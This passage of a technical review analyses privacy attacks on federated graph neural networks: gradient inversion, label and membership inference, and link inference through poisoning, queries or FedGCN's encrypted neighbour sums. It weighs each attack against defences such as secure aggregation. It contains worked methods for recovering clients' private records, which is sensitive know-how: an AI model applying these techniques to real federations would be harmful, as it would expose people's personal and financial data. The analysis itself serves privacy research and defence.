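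GRAIN succeeds much less often on larger graphs. Across three chemical datasets, it recovered 82% of molecules with up to 15 non-hydrogen atoms from a GCN's gradients, 44% of those with 16 to 25, and 5% of larger ones. Larger graphs can be assembled in many more ways, and the search often hit its 15-minute limit. In social networks, hardly any two people have identical features, so the attacker can merge all matching nodes at once. On Pokec, GRAIN exactly recovered 17 of 20 graphs with 25 to 30 nodes this way, but only 3 of 20 with 50 to 60.

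Other changes to the set-up made the attack less successful but did not stop it. On CiteSeer with a GAT, exact recovery fell from 61% to 32% when the features did not include the number of neighbours. On Tox21 with a GCN, it fell from 68% to 49% when the network was already partly trained.

### Why attention networks leak more

The two designs differ in how they treat nodes whose features always enter the same sums with the same weight. In the four-customer graph, a and d have the same neighbours, b and c, so a plain GNN layer always adds x_a and x_d together. Its gradient depends only on their total, (1, 1, 1), and the attacker cannot tell from this gradient which of the two customers has the loan. Kipf and Welling's layer also links each node to itself, which makes b and c the indistinguishable pair instead.

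A GAT computes the weight of each link from the vectors of the two nodes it connects. Customers a and d have different features, so their links to b and c get different weights, and the gradient contains different combinations of their vectors. This makes it possible to test x_a and x_d separately.

Drencheva and colleagues prove that, in general, a node's vector passes the span check exactly when its row in ∂L/∂Y is not a combination of the other rows. On CiteSeer, they found that this condition almost always held for every node in a GAT. In a GCN it often fails for some nodes, but the attacker can usually still recover most of them.

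### Finding the links first

GRAIN works outwards from the features of single nodes, whereas *GraphDLG* (Wei, Gong and colleagues, 2026) begins with the links. Its attacker listens to the traffic between a client and the server, knows the model's weights, and has other graphs to practise on. The attacker could be another client using its own training data.

The attacker first obtains the graph embedding by dividing the gradients. It then runs its practice graphs through the current GNN and trains a second network, the decoder, to predict each graph's adjacency matrix from its embedding. It applies the decoder to the client's embedding to predict the links in the client's graph. Because the practice graphs may differ from the client's, the training also includes a penalty that pulls their embeddings closer together.

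Once the attacker has the links, the features follow from linear equations. In GRAIN's formula, ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y, the last factor depends on the links, the weights of later layers and the error, and the attacker can now compute it. Suppose a's row in ∂L/∂Y is (1, 2), b's row is (1, −1), and the gradient's row for the loan feature is (1, 2). If loan_a and loan_b are the two unknown values, then:

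- loan_a + loan_b = 1
- 2 · loan_a − loan_b = 2

The solution is 1 for a and 0 for b, so a has a loan and b does not. If the GNN has several layers, the attacker solves for the input vectors of the last layer, uses them to set up the equations for the layer before, and works back to the original features.

The result is approximate. The attacker has to guess which numbers ReLU set to zero in the last layer, and Wei and colleagues assume it set none. There are also too few equations if the graph has more nodes than the layer has outputs. Their main tests used layers with 16 outputs, while molecules in MUTAG, one of their datasets, have about 18 atoms on average. But widening the layers to 64 or 128 outputs did not improve the recovered features, so this shortage cannot explain all the errors.

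Wei and colleagues compared GraphDLG with seven other attacks and with random guessing, but not with GRAIN. For links, the table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the attack scores a real link higher than an unlinked pair of nodes; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For features, it gives the share of nodes whose type the attack identified correctly.

| Dataset | Links, GraphDLG | Links, best other attack | Node types, GraphDLG | Node types, best other attack |
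|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.90 | 0.53 | 74% | 71% |
| PTC_MR | 0.89 | 0.57 | 73% | 70% |
| AIDS | 0.77 | 0.55 | 62% | 54% |
| ENZYMES | 0.66 | 0.53 | 61% | 52% |
| PROTEINS | 0.66 | 0.53 | 62% | 49% |

The large advantage on links depends heavily on the practice graphs. With practice molecules from other datasets, the AUC for MUTAG stayed between 0.86 and 0.88. With randomly generated graphs, it dropped to between 0.58 and 0.62. Wei and colleagues point out that 87.73% of the entries in the adjacency matrix were still correct, but an attacker would score about the same by predicting no links at all, since few pairs of atoms share a bond. The figure was also identical for all four kinds of random graph. The decoder therefore seems to rely largely on the typical structure of molecules.

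Accuracy on node types also stayed at exactly 74.35% with the random graphs, although the attacker computes the features from the recovered links. Little of that score can depend on getting the links right. GraphDLG shows that a gradient can add to what an attacker already knows about similar graphs, but it is weaker evidence than GRAIN that the gradient alone reveals the graph's structure.

### Adjusting a random graph until the gradients match

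Two attacks from 2024 follow DLG more closely. They start from a random graph, compute its gradient, and change its features and links step by step to bring that gradient closer to the client's. Because a link is either present or absent, it can't be adjusted gradually, so the attacker treats each possible link as a number between 0 and 1 and converts it to present or absent at the end.

Sinha and colleagues' attack, GLG, favours reconstructions with few links and with similar features on linked nodes, which are typical of social networks. They tested it on graphs of Facebook pages and GitHub developers, using a random node and everything within three links of it. They measured the error in the reconstructed features relative to the size of the true values, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the error from guessing all zeros.

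When the network assigned one label to the whole subgraph, 97% to 98% of the links that GLG predicted were real, but the features it recovered had errors of about 0.6. The features of a single labelled node were much easier to recover with GraphSAGE, where the error was about 0.003, than with a GCN, where it was 0.8 to 1.3 on the same two datasets. This fits the analysis by division, since only GraphSAGE has a separate weight matrix for the node's own features.

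Some of GLG's strongest results, including almost perfect recovery of both features and links from GraphSAGE, require a separate gradient for every node. A client in ordinary federated training adds these gradients together before sending them. But Sinha and colleagues prove that an attacker who already knows the features can calculate the links from the gradient of a whole GraphSAGE graph, provided no node's features are a combination of the others'. Such an attacker might have the customer records but not the payments.

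GLG did much worse when Wei and colleagues ran it on their five datasets, with an AUC for links between 0.52 and 0.55. They used GCNs, allowed at most 100 rounds of adjustment, and attacked molecules and proteins, whose linked nodes need not be similar. Sinha and colleagues found that the starting graph matters a great deal for molecules. With GraphSAGE on the FRANKENSTEIN dataset, 38% of the entries in the recovered adjacency matrix were wrong after a random start, but none were when every entry of the starting graph was 0.2.

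*FedGIG* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient matching to recover links in molecules. During the search, it makes every link run in both directions and keeps only the strongest few at each node. A second network, trained on other molecules from the same dataset, then fills in common shapes such as rings and chains.

FedGIG reports an accuracy of 89% to 94% on five datasets. As with GraphDLG, most of the correct predictions are for pairs of atoms with no bond. A stricter measure divides the number of correctly predicted links by the number that appear in either the real or the reconstructed graph. FedGIG scored 0.43 to 0.56 on this measure, and its AUC was 0.66 to 0.76. It recovers a good part of the structure of many molecules, but the reconstructions have many wrong or missing links.

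### Inferring a client's mix of labels

An attacker may not need to reconstruct a client's graph. *Fed-Listing*, an attack by Nakarmi and colleagues, infers only the client's mix of labels. The server must see the last-layer weights that the client sends back in every round (50 in their tests). It subtracts the weights it sent out and keeps the sequence of changes. It also needs another labelled graph with the same classes, for which the researchers set aside 20% of each dataset.

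The server divides this graph among simulated clients with different label mixes and runs its own federated training. It then trains a small network to predict a client's label mix from the sequence of changes in that client's last layer, and applies the network to the real client. The server needs no access to the real client's features or links. Unlike GRAIN, the attack also works when clients train for a while before sending their weights.

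The attacks in the table target GCNs. Each score is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true class shares. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If a client's nodes are split 50–50 between two classes and the attacker predicts 60–40, the score is 0.2.

| Dataset | Random mix, Fed-Listing | Random mix, guessing | Single label, Fed-Listing | Single label, guessing |
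|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.18 | 0.47 | 1.29 | 1.79 |
| PubMed | 0.09 | 0.58 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Citeseer | 0.11 | 0.34 | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.23 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.73 |

For clients with a random mix of labels, the predictions were close to the true shares. They were much worse for clients whose nodes all had the same label, and worse than random guessing for such clients on PubMed and Citeseer. With an artificially generated graph in place of real data, the error for a random mix rose to 0.31 on Cora and 0.71 on Amazon Computers. When the server tampered with the weights, as in *EC-LDA*, its predictions were nearly perfect in the same tests.

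### Which clients are at risk

The exact reconstructions apply most directly to laboratories that train on one small molecule at a time. Molecules have discrete features in a standard format, and many have fewer atoms than a typical embedding has dimensions.

A bank's data differs on several of these points. An attacker cannot list every possible payment amount, unless the bank sorts amounts into a few ranges. A large number of nodes offers stronger protection. If a bank computes one gradient over 10,000 customers, their vectors will normally span all 300 dimensions of a layer, and the span check will no longer rule out any candidate customer. Training on small groups of customers would remove this protection.

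GRAIN also assumes that the client sends the gradient of a single step, but in federated averaging clients usually take several steps before sending an update. Drencheva and colleagues leave this case to later work. Taking several steps may not protect individual nodes, because the client's node features stay the same across steps. With plain gradient descent, the total change in the first layer's weights is still a combination of the node vectors, so the server could still test candidate nodes. Reconstructing neighbourhoods would be harder, because the embeddings change from step to step.

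Sending less of the gradient does not help much either. When clients kept only the largest entries and set the rest to zero, GraphDLG did not get noticeably worse at recovering features until they had removed 99% of the entries. Even then, it recovered the links almost as well as before.

Encrypted aggregation is more effective because all of these attacks start from a single client's update. It hides that update from the server and from anyone listening to the traffic, so they have no individual gradient to divide or to test guesses against, and no record of any one client's last layer.

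The encryption has to cover the parts of the update that attacks use. FedML-HE leaves some weights readable, and the attack in *Fed-Listing* needs only the last layer. When clients encrypt the whole update and too few participants collude to uncover it, an attacker sees only the total, not the individual update that these attacks need.

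## What the summed update and the trained model still reveal

Encrypted aggregation hides each client's update inside a total. To see what this does to the attacks on single gradients, take the laboratory whose molecule had the embedding (2, 1) and an error of 0.3, so that its gradients were (0.6, 0.3) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. A second laboratory now trains on a molecule with the embedding (0, 4) and an error of 0.1, which gives gradients of (0, 0.4) and 0.1. An observer of the totals has only (0.6, 0.7) and 0.4, and dividing them gives

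(0.6, 0.7) / 0.4 = (1.5, 1.75)

This is a weighted average of the two laboratories' embeddings, rather than either one alone. The first laboratory's embedding makes up three quarters of the average because its error is three times as large. Countless other pairs of molecules would produce the same result.

The division failed in the same way when one laboratory trained on two molecules at once. If all clients take a single step from the same weights, the combined gradient equals the gradient one client would compute from everyone's data. Encryption therefore turns many small batches into one large batch, and a client's protection depends on how much data the others add.

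### When only one other client contributes

With only two laboratories, summing the updates hides very little. Each laboratory receives the new weights after every round and still has the old ones. If the server averages the updates, either laboratory can calculate the total from the difference between the old and new weights. The second laboratory subtracts its own gradients from the total, which leaves the first laboratory's gradients, (0.6, 0.3) and 0.3. It then divides (0.6, 0.3) by 0.3 to get (2, 1).

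Every attack on a single gradient then works as before, with the other laboratory as the attacker instead of the server. If the server weights the updates by the number of training examples and the second laboratory does not know the first one's number, the second laboratory recovers the gradient only up to an unknown factor. This factor cancels in the division and does not affect the span check, which tests whether a candidate node fits the pattern in the gradient.

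Encryption still protects both laboratories from an outside server that colludes with neither. But it does not protect two banks from each other, or one bank from two others that belong to the same group and pool what they know.

### When all the clients' graphs are small

The span check can also work directly on a total. Let the rows of X₁ be the first client's node vectors and let G₁ be its ∂L/∂Y, so that its gradient for the layer's weights is X₁ᵀG₁. Adding the second client's gradient gives

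X₁ᵀG₁ + X₂ᵀG₂ = [X₁; X₂]ᵀ [G₁; G₂]

where the semicolon means that one matrix is stacked on top of the other. The right-hand side has the same form as a single client's gradient. Each column of the total is a weighted sum of node vectors from both clients, and the same holds for any number of clients. Weighting the clients differently changes the coefficients but not the span.

The check can therefore rule out wrong candidates as long as the clients have fewer nodes in total than each node's vector has entries. To recover every node, the layer also needs at least as many outputs as there are nodes. With fewer outputs, the rows of the stacked G cannot all be independent, and their independence is the condition that Drencheva and colleagues derived for a node to pass the check.

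Suppose a layer has 300 inputs and 300 outputs, and each laboratory trains on one molecule of 18 atoms. Ten laboratories have 180 atoms in total, so the check still works. Seventeen laboratories have 306, which is more than 300, so normally every candidate would pass. Atoms with identical vectors count only once, so the true limit on the number of atoms is somewhat higher. A laboratory that trains on 20 such molecules at a time has 360 atoms and exceeds the limit on its own.

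A candidate that passes the check must belong to some client, but the attacker cannot tell which one. The rest of the attack is also harder, because the attacker has to sort the pieces into separate molecules and, with no individual gradient for comparison, can confirm the result only by reconstructing all of them. GRAIN failed on most large molecules even when it had a single client's gradient. Drencheva and colleagues tested the attack only on single-client gradients, so this extension to totals is a derivation, and their success rates do not apply to it.

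### How leakage falls as clients join

For larger groups, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, derived an upper limit on what the total reveals. They use mutual information, which measures in bits how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In each round, the total reveals at most

C · d / ((N − 1) · B) + (d / 2) · log(N / (N − 1))

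about any one client's update. N is the number of clients and B the number of examples each client uses per step. d is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, which is often far smaller than the number of weights. C depends on how the gradients are distributed.

Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. Compared with 2 clients, having 10 divides the second term by 6.6, and having 100 divides it by 69. Over T rounds, the limit is T times as high. Clients that drop out or collude with the observer do not count towards N, because the observer can subtract their contributions. If only the target is left, N is 1 and the formula gives no limit, which agrees with the case of the two laboratories.

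The proof requires that all clients draw their data independently from the same distribution. This assumption fails for banks with different kinds of customers. It also fails for banks whose customers pay each other, because the payment from a to c appears in both banks' records. The proof also requires the gradients to follow a well-behaved distribution, and Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that the models they cite to support this assumption exclude networks with ReLU.

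They also estimated the leakage in experiments on images. With more than 20 clients and 32 images per step, each round revealed less than 2% of the information in a client's batch of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and less than 5% for small colour photographs (CIFAR10). Smaller batches leaked a larger share. The leakage grew steadily with the number of rounds, so training methods that finish sooner can leak less overall. Training a simple model to 85% accuracy on MNIST leaked 0.11% of a client's data when clients sent single gradients, and 0.058% with federated averaging.

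These percentages are averages, so even a low one leaves room for an attacker to learn one particular fact with certainty. Elkordy and colleagues put the information in one CIFAR10 image at 1,403 bits, so a batch of 32 contains about 45,000 bits. Five percent of that is more than 2,200 bits, and recording whether a customer has been overdrawn takes only one.

### Comparing totals from different rounds

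In many federations, only some of the clients take part in each round, which lets an observer combine totals from different rounds. Suppose three clients have the numbers 4, 7 and 1, as in the masking example, and two of them contribute in each round.

| Round | Clients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 5 |

Adding the totals of rounds 1 and 3 and subtracting the total of round 2 gives 8, which is twice client 1's number. The observer can then work out all three numbers, even though the masks worked perfectly in every round.

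Real updates change from round to round, so the equations hold only approximately. An earlier attack by Lam and colleagues used linear regression to estimate each client's average update. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, found it more effective to estimate only the part of the update needed to answer a particular question, such as whether a client trained on a certain record.

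Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that can read the totals, knows who took part in each round, and has some data similar to the clients'. For each round, it uses this data to compute practice updates, some with the target record and some without, and trains a detector to tell them apart. The detector multiplies each entry of an update by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because this is linear, the score of a total is the sum of the clients' scores. The server can therefore solve for one score per client instead of millions of entries, which is much less prone to error. It then works out which clients most probably have the record, giving more weight to rounds in which the detector was accurate.

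Kerkouche and colleagues tested the attack on three image datasets with 50 clients, of which ten took part in each round and five had the target image. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that had the image with the share of clients with the image that were flagged. Flagging every client would score 0.18. In two of the tests, the attack's score peaked at 0.79 and 0.86. The attack needed roughly 100 rounds, twice the number of clients, to become accurate. It did worse when there were more clients and when each client had more images, because one image then has less effect on that client's update.

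Masking weakens membership inference here but does not stop it. Encryption with keys held by the clients hides the totals from the server, but a client that knows who took part can run the same attack on the weights it receives.

Who takes part matters more than the kind of encryption. If the same banks contribute to every round, every total has the same terms, so the server cannot solve the equations for any one bank. A small group of banks can arrange this, although a single absence gives the server a second, different equation. In very large deployments, *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) notes, a phone probably takes part only once, which leaves too few equations. Elkordy and colleagues suggest choosing a subset of clients for each round so that each is exposed less often, but changing the subset also gives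 the server different equations.

### Sending different weights to different clients

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can isolate one client's gradient in a single round, however many clients take part. The server sends the target the real weights and sends every other client altered weights that produce a zero gradient, so the total equals the target's gradient.

ReLU makes this easy. While its output stays at zero, small changes in the weights have no effect, so the gradient is zero. The server can make a layer output zero for any data by setting its weights to zero and its biases to negative numbers. If the server does this to the second laboratory's last GNN layer, the laboratory's graph embedding and its gradient for the weights of the final linear layer both become (0, 0). The total for these weights is then (0.6, 0.3), which is what the first laboratory sent.

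The final layer's bias is an exception. No ReLU follows it, so the second laboratory still contributes its error there, and the server cannot get (2, 1) by division. But the span check and gradient matching can work with the weights' gradients alone, and Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed photographs without this bias gradient. The attack also works with federated averaging, because clients with zero gradients return the altered weights unchanged and the server can subtract them.

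A client that looked at its weights might notice an entire layer set to zero. A subtler version of the attack alters only enough of the model to control a few gradient entries, such as two out of millions. The server prepares the target's model so that these entries are non-zero only if the target's data have a certain property, such as including a particular record. It makes the same entries zero for all other clients, so it can tell from the total whether the target's data have that property.

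The security proof of Bonawitz and colleagues covers how the clients' inputs are added, but not a server that influences those inputs. These attacks therefore do not contradict the proof, and masking does not stop them. Keys held by the clients are a better defence. The server could still encrypt altered weights with the public key and send them out, but it could not read the resulting total without a client's help.

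Clients can also check that they all received the same weights, for instance by comparing a short fingerprint of the weights before they train. This would detect a server that sends different weights to different clients, but not one that sends the same manipulated weights to everyone. Kerkouche and colleagues point to cryptographic protocols that let clients verify the server's work, which require extra computation but do not make the model less accurate.

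### Mislabelling a customer to find their links

Clients need the combined model to train, so encrypted aggregation cannot hide it from them. A malicious client can also influence this model through its own updates. In *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a client disturbs the training of one of its own nodes and observes which other nodes' predictions change.

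Suppose bank A wants to know which customers of bank B deal with its customer a.

1. When training has almost finished, bank A records the model's predictions for the customers of bank B that it is interested in.
2. For several rounds, it trains with the wrong label for a, for example "fraud" instead of "no fraud". In a stronger version, it changes its update so that the model's error on a grows instead of shrinking.
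3. It records the predictions again and measures how far each one has moved.
4. It infers a link wherever the change exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, it first tries the attack on customers of its own whose links it knows.

Bank A must therefore be able to get predictions for bank B's customers before and after the disturbance. It could get them from a shared service that scores those customers, or run the model itself if it has their records. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can get node features from public sources, which is plausible for scientific papers but less so for bank accounts.

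They tested the attack with five clients, including a malicious one that disturbed the training for 40 of the 500 epochs. The table gives the attack's precision on a GCN, which is the share of inferred neighbours that were correct. The last two columns show the results with defences against manipulated updates. FLTrust compares each update with one computed from trusted data, and FLDetector looks for clients whose updates depart from their expected course.

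| Dataset | Wrong label | Increased error | Increased error, FLTrust | Increased error, FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 94% | 95% | 76% | 70% |
| Citeseer | 89% | 91% | 79% | 66% |
| PubMed | 92% | 93% | 70% | 69% |

On Citeseer, the stronger version found 92% of true neighbours according to Yang and colleagues' introduction, and 95% according to their detailed results. (They use "FedGCN" to mean any GCN trained in a federation, not the method of Yao and colleagues.) Adding clients offers limited protection. With 15 clients, one of them malicious, precision on Cora was still about 91%.

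The attack is better at detecting whether two nodes are close than whether they share a link. On Cora, the change in predictions separated direct neighbours from unconnected nodes with an AUC of 0.98, but from nodes two steps away with an AUC of only 0.72. The lower AUC is hard to reconcile with a precision of 95%, because Yang and colleagues count an inferred neighbour as correct only if its distance is also right.

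The four-customer graph shows how such confusion can arise. The wrong label changes the weights rather than travelling along the edges, and this affects every customer whose neighbour sum resembles a's. Customers a and d have never paid each other, but both have the neighbour sum (1, 2, 1), so in a one-layer network any change in the weights that moves a's prediction moves d's by exactly as much.

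The choice of which node to disturb also limits the attack. Yang and colleagues picked nodes that had no links in the attacker's own data, and added a new node if no such node existed. An invented customer has no dealings with another bank to discover, so the attack mainly threatens real customers with accounts at the malicious bank.

The stronger version of the attack also reduced the model's training accuracy on Cora from about 95% to 71%, and accuracy later recovered only to 83–85%. The other clients would probably notice the drop but not know who caused it.

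Yang and colleagues did not test encrypted aggregation, but it would not affect the attack, since the attacker uses only its own update and the combined model. Encryption could even help the attacker because, as Kerkouche and colleagues observe, most defences against manipulated updates have to inspect each client's update, which encryption is meant to prevent. Banks that encrypt may therefore have to give up the defences in the last two columns.

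The method that Kerkouche and colleagues use to find which client has a particular record can also identify some clients that sabotage training, using only the summed updates. They tested it on clients that reverse their entire update or train to increase the error on all their data. A client that disturbs a single node would affect the sums much less, making it harder to detect.

### Links from the gradients returned to a client

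In a vertical split, a client can look for links without manipulating anything. In *Link Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Graph Learning*, Zari, Xu and colleagues consider a social network that has the graph and half of its users' features, a second company that has the other half, and a server that has the labels. As in the vertical design of Chen and colleagues, both clients send embeddings to the server and get back a gradient for each person's embedding. The second company compares the gradients for every pair of people and infers that two people are friends if their gradients point in nearly the same direction.

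This works because the gradients reveal labels. If the server's network is a single linear layer that chooses between two classes, the gradient for a person is

(prediction − label) · A

where A is the part of the layer's weights that applies to the company's embedding. The factor in brackets is the same error as in the molecule examples, positive for label 0 and negative for label 1. Two people with the same label therefore have gradients in the same direction, and two with different labels have gradients in opposite directions. In many graphs, nodes with the same label are more likely to share an edge.

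Zari and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets with a server network of two layers. It was more accurate than comparing the company's own features or embeddings on five of them. On three, the advantage was at least 10 percentage points. They also compared it with simply assuming a link between any two nodes with the same label. On a sample of 10,000 linked and 10,000 unlinked pairs from a graph of Amazon products, the two methods agreed almost completely:

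| Method | Pairs flagged | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing gradients | 9,740 | 8,110 | 1,630 |
| Comparing labels | 9,811 | 8,192 | 1,619 |

In this sample, 83% of the pairs flagged by comparing gradients were linked, but half of all pairs in the sample were linked. The full graph has 119,081 links among 29 million possible pairs. At the same error rates, the attack would flag nearly five million pairs, of which only about 2% would be linked. The attack is therefore more useful for testing a suspicion that two particular people are linked than for mapping a whole network.

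Encrypted aggregation does not stop this attack because the attack involves no sum over clients. The second company needs a separate gradient for each person to train its network. Zari and colleagues found that randomly changing some of the labels protected links better than adding noise to the edges, which fits their explanation that the leak comes from the labels.

### Who was in the training data, and whose data it was

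A malicious client might try to learn whether any client trained on a node, or which client did. *Who Owns This Sample* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates these two questions, and encryption affects them very differently.

For the first question, the attacker uses the combined model and a public graph of the same kind as the clients' graphs, such as another citation network. It trains its own GNN on part of the public graph, then trains a classifier to tell from a node's first-layer embedding whether the node was in the training set. It applies this classifier to the combined model's embeddings of the nodes in question, whose features it must already have.

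The table shows the range of AUCs across five federated training methods, with five clients and a GCN. CS-MIA is an older membership attack designed for federated learning but not for graphs.

| Dataset | Li and colleagues | CS-MIA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.82–0.84 | 0.58–0.75 |
| Citeseer | 0.86–0.87 | 0.60–0.75 |
| PubMed | 0.65–0.72 | 0.53–0.59 |

The advantage comes largely from the public graph. Without it, the AUC fell below 0.60 on Cora and PubMed. Li and colleagues also report results for the public graph that worked best on each dataset, which a real attacker could not know in advance. Their reported improvement of up to 72% over earlier attacks comes from a comparison with a method that did no better than guessing. The results for Cora and Citeseer are still a clear sign that the combined model can reveal membership. Yang and colleagues ran a standard membership attack on federated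 GNNs and identified members with 84% to 92% accuracy.

To find out which client a node belongs to, the attacker intercepts the gradients that the other clients send. It uses gradient matching to reconstruct an approximate graph for each client, then computes a typical embedding for each class of nodes in that graph. It assigns the node to the client whose typical embedding for the node's class is most similar to the node's own embedding. On PubMed, the attack identified the correct client for about 44% of nodes with three clients and 18% with ten, compared with 33% and 10% for guessing.

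Encrypted aggregation stops this form of the search for the owner, because the attacker can no longer read individual gradients. It does not affect the membership attack, which relies only on the combined model. With two clients, membership alone identifies the owner, because if a customer's record was in the training data and bank A did not supply it, bank B did. In larger groups, a server that can read totals from many rounds may still identify the owner with the method of Kerkouche and colleagues.

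### Asking the finished model

After training, an outsider may be able to reveal links by submitting inputs. Suppose the banks offer a service that scores customers with a one-layer GNN, using the real payments between them. An outsider who cannot see the payments, but can change a's features in a query, changes a's overdraft from 1 to 0. Customer c is a neighbour of a, so c's neighbour sum drops from (1, 2, 2) to (1, 2, 1), and c's score normally changes. Customer d's sum stays at (1, 2, 1), so d's score does not change. This distinguishes c, which is linked to a, from d, which is not. The wrong label for a, by contrast, would have affected the predictions for a and d equally.

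The LinkTeller attack uses this principle. In their comparison, Yang and colleagues measured its precision for a GCN at 77% on Cora, 73% on Citeseer and 79% on PubMed. A simpler attack, which looks for nodes with similar predictions, achieved only 37% to 38%.

To use LinkTeller, the attacker must be able to submit altered features and see the scores of other customers in the same graph. A service that accepts only stored records, or returns a score only to the customer's own bank, would make this much harder. A service that computes each score from the customer's own features alone would not reveal links in this way, but it would lose the information from neighbours that the GNN was meant to use. Encrypting the updates during training does not affect LinkTeller, because the scores come from the finished model running on the real graph.

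## What a client learns from encrypted sums of its neighbours' data

FedGCN's encryption hides the neighbour sums from the server, but clients must decrypt the sums to train. A neighbour sum often has only a few terms. Cora's 5,429 citations give each paper four neighbours on average, and some of these may belong to the client that receives the sum.

### How FedGCN exchanges the sums

For customer a, bank A encrypts x_b = (0, 1, 1) and bank B encrypts x_c = (1, 1, 0), both with the key that all clients share. The server adds the two ciphertexts, and bank A decrypts the result to get (1, 2, 1).

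One exchange is enough because training changes only the weights, and these come into the calculation after the first addition. If s_b and s_c are the neighbour sums of b and c, a two-layer network computes its prediction for a as

σ₂((σ₁(s_b W₁) + σ₁(s_c W₁)) W₂)

With the weight matrix from the first worked example, s_b = (2, 2, 1) gives the embedding (1, 0) and s_c = (1, 2, 2) gives (0, 3). Bank A also needs c's total because it adds the two embeddings to get (1, 3) before running the second layer.

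Yao and colleagues call this the two-hop version. In the one-hop version, each client receives only the totals for its own nodes, so Bank A leaves c out of the second layer and uses (1, 0) instead of (1, 3). In practice, this lowers accuracy only slightly. On OGBN-ArXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, both versions were about as accurate as training on the pooled graph. On Cora, when every client had the same mixture of classes, training converged after 32 rounds with the two-hop version, 40 with the one-hop version, and 235 with no exchange. The one-hop exchange needs about half as much traffic as the two-hop exchange.

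### Subtracting one's own customers

Bank A knows its own customers' features and all of their links, so it can remove the terms it already has:

- From a's total: (1, 2, 1) − x_b = (1, 1, 0) = x_c
- From b's total: (2, 2, 1) − x_a − x_c = (0, 1, 0) = x_d

Bank A now has the complete records of both of bank B's customers, although the server saw only ciphertexts and everyone followed the protocol. Stronger encryption would not prevent this, because bank A uses only the totals it is supposed to receive.

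Yao and colleagues recognise part of this problem. If a node has only one neighbour at other clients, they suggest leaving that neighbour out of the sum or adding noise. They expect leaving it out to have little effect on the model, since it removes only one node. In the example, c is a's only neighbour at bank B, so leaving c out reduces a's total to x_b, which bank A already knows.

Customer b has two neighbours at bank B, so the rule leaves its total unchanged. Subtracting x_a gives

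(2, 2, 1) − (1, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 0) = x_c + x_d

Bank A learns that customers c and d both draw a salary and that neither has been overdrawn. It also learns that one of them has a loan, but it cannot tell which.

The two-hop version settles this as well. Bank A also receives c's total, (1, 2, 2), and can subtract its own customers from it:

(1, 2, 2) − x_a − x_b = (0, 1, 0) = x_d

The loan must then belong to c. The rule does not prevent this, because c has two neighbours at another client. But both are customers of bank A, so only one term is unknown. In every total, a stricter rule would count the terms the recipient does not already know.

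The subtraction also reveals that c and d have dealt with each other, which bank A had no reason to know. If they had not, the result would have been (0, 0, 0). If bank B had more customers, the result would be the sum over all of c's neighbours there, and bank A would not know how many there were unless some features revealed the number. For example, if every customer has exactly one type of account, the entries for the account types add up to the number of neighbours.

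How much bank A learns also depends on the design of the layer. If each node has a link to itself, as in Kipf and Welling's network, c's total includes x_c too. With lone neighbours removed, bank A can then extract only x_c + x_d from the totals, so it can't tell whether the loan belongs to c or d. But Kipf and Welling also scale each edge according to how many links its two nodes have. In b's total, a loan would count 0.25 if it belonged to c and 0.29 if it belonged to d, so a bank that knows how many links c and d have can tell whose loan it is. In their tests, Yao and colleagues instead divide each total by the number of neighbours, which gives all neighbours the same weight. A client can undo this division for its own nodes because it knows how many neighbours they have.

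### Comparing the totals of different nodes

A client can recover one customer's data by comparing totals, even when each total has several unknown terms. Suppose one of bank A's customers deals with c, d and e at bank B, and another deals with only c and d there. Bank A removes its own customers' data from both totals, then subtracts the second from the first, which leaves x_e, the data of customer e.

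Each bank A customer with links to bank B gives one equation, and each bank B customer they are linked to is an unknown. Suppose one of bank A's customers deals with c and d, another with c and e, and a third with d and e. No single total reveals any one customer's data, but the three together determine x_c, x_d and x_e, as the totals from different training rounds did in the earlier example.

A large bank is well placed to recover the data of a small bank's customers from these sums. If 500 of its customers deal with 50 customers of the small bank, it has ten times as many equations as unknowns. It can solve for the data of all 50 unless many of the equations are redundant.

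A client can also compare totals from different times. FedGCN assumes a fixed graph, but real banks would have to repeat the exchange as new payments arrive. If b starts dealing with a new customer e, whose features are (0, 0, 1), b's total rises from (2, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 2). If nothing else has changed, subtracting the old total from the new one gives e's record.

Even when the equations have no unique solution, a client can learn a lot from counts of yes-or-no features. A count of zero means none of the unknown neighbours has the feature, and a count equal to their number means all of them do. The table shows how often either case occurs if neighbours have the feature independently of each other.

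| Unknown neighbours in the sum | Feature that half of customers have | Feature that 5% of customers have |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 6% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |

When a feature is rare, a client that can be certain about a neighbour almost always learns that the neighbour does not have it. This may be harmless for an overdraft, but it matters if the bank wants to rule out a suspicion. A count of 1 among ten neighbours does not reveal which one has the feature, but it raises the probability for each from 5% to 10%.

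### Attention networks need more than a sum

A graph attention network recomputes the weights it gives to neighbours throughout training, so a plain sum computed in advance is not enough. *FedGAT* (Ambekar, Yao and colleagues, 2024) approximates these weights with a polynomial so that one exchange before training still suffices.

Let z_j be a weighted combination of neighbour j's features. To evaluate the polynomial, a client needs the sums of z_j, z_j², z_j³ and so on over all neighbours, and the same sums with each term multiplied by that neighbour's features. The tests used powers up to 16. The weights in z_j change every round, so the server prepares a set of matrices for each node that lets the client compute the sums for any weights.

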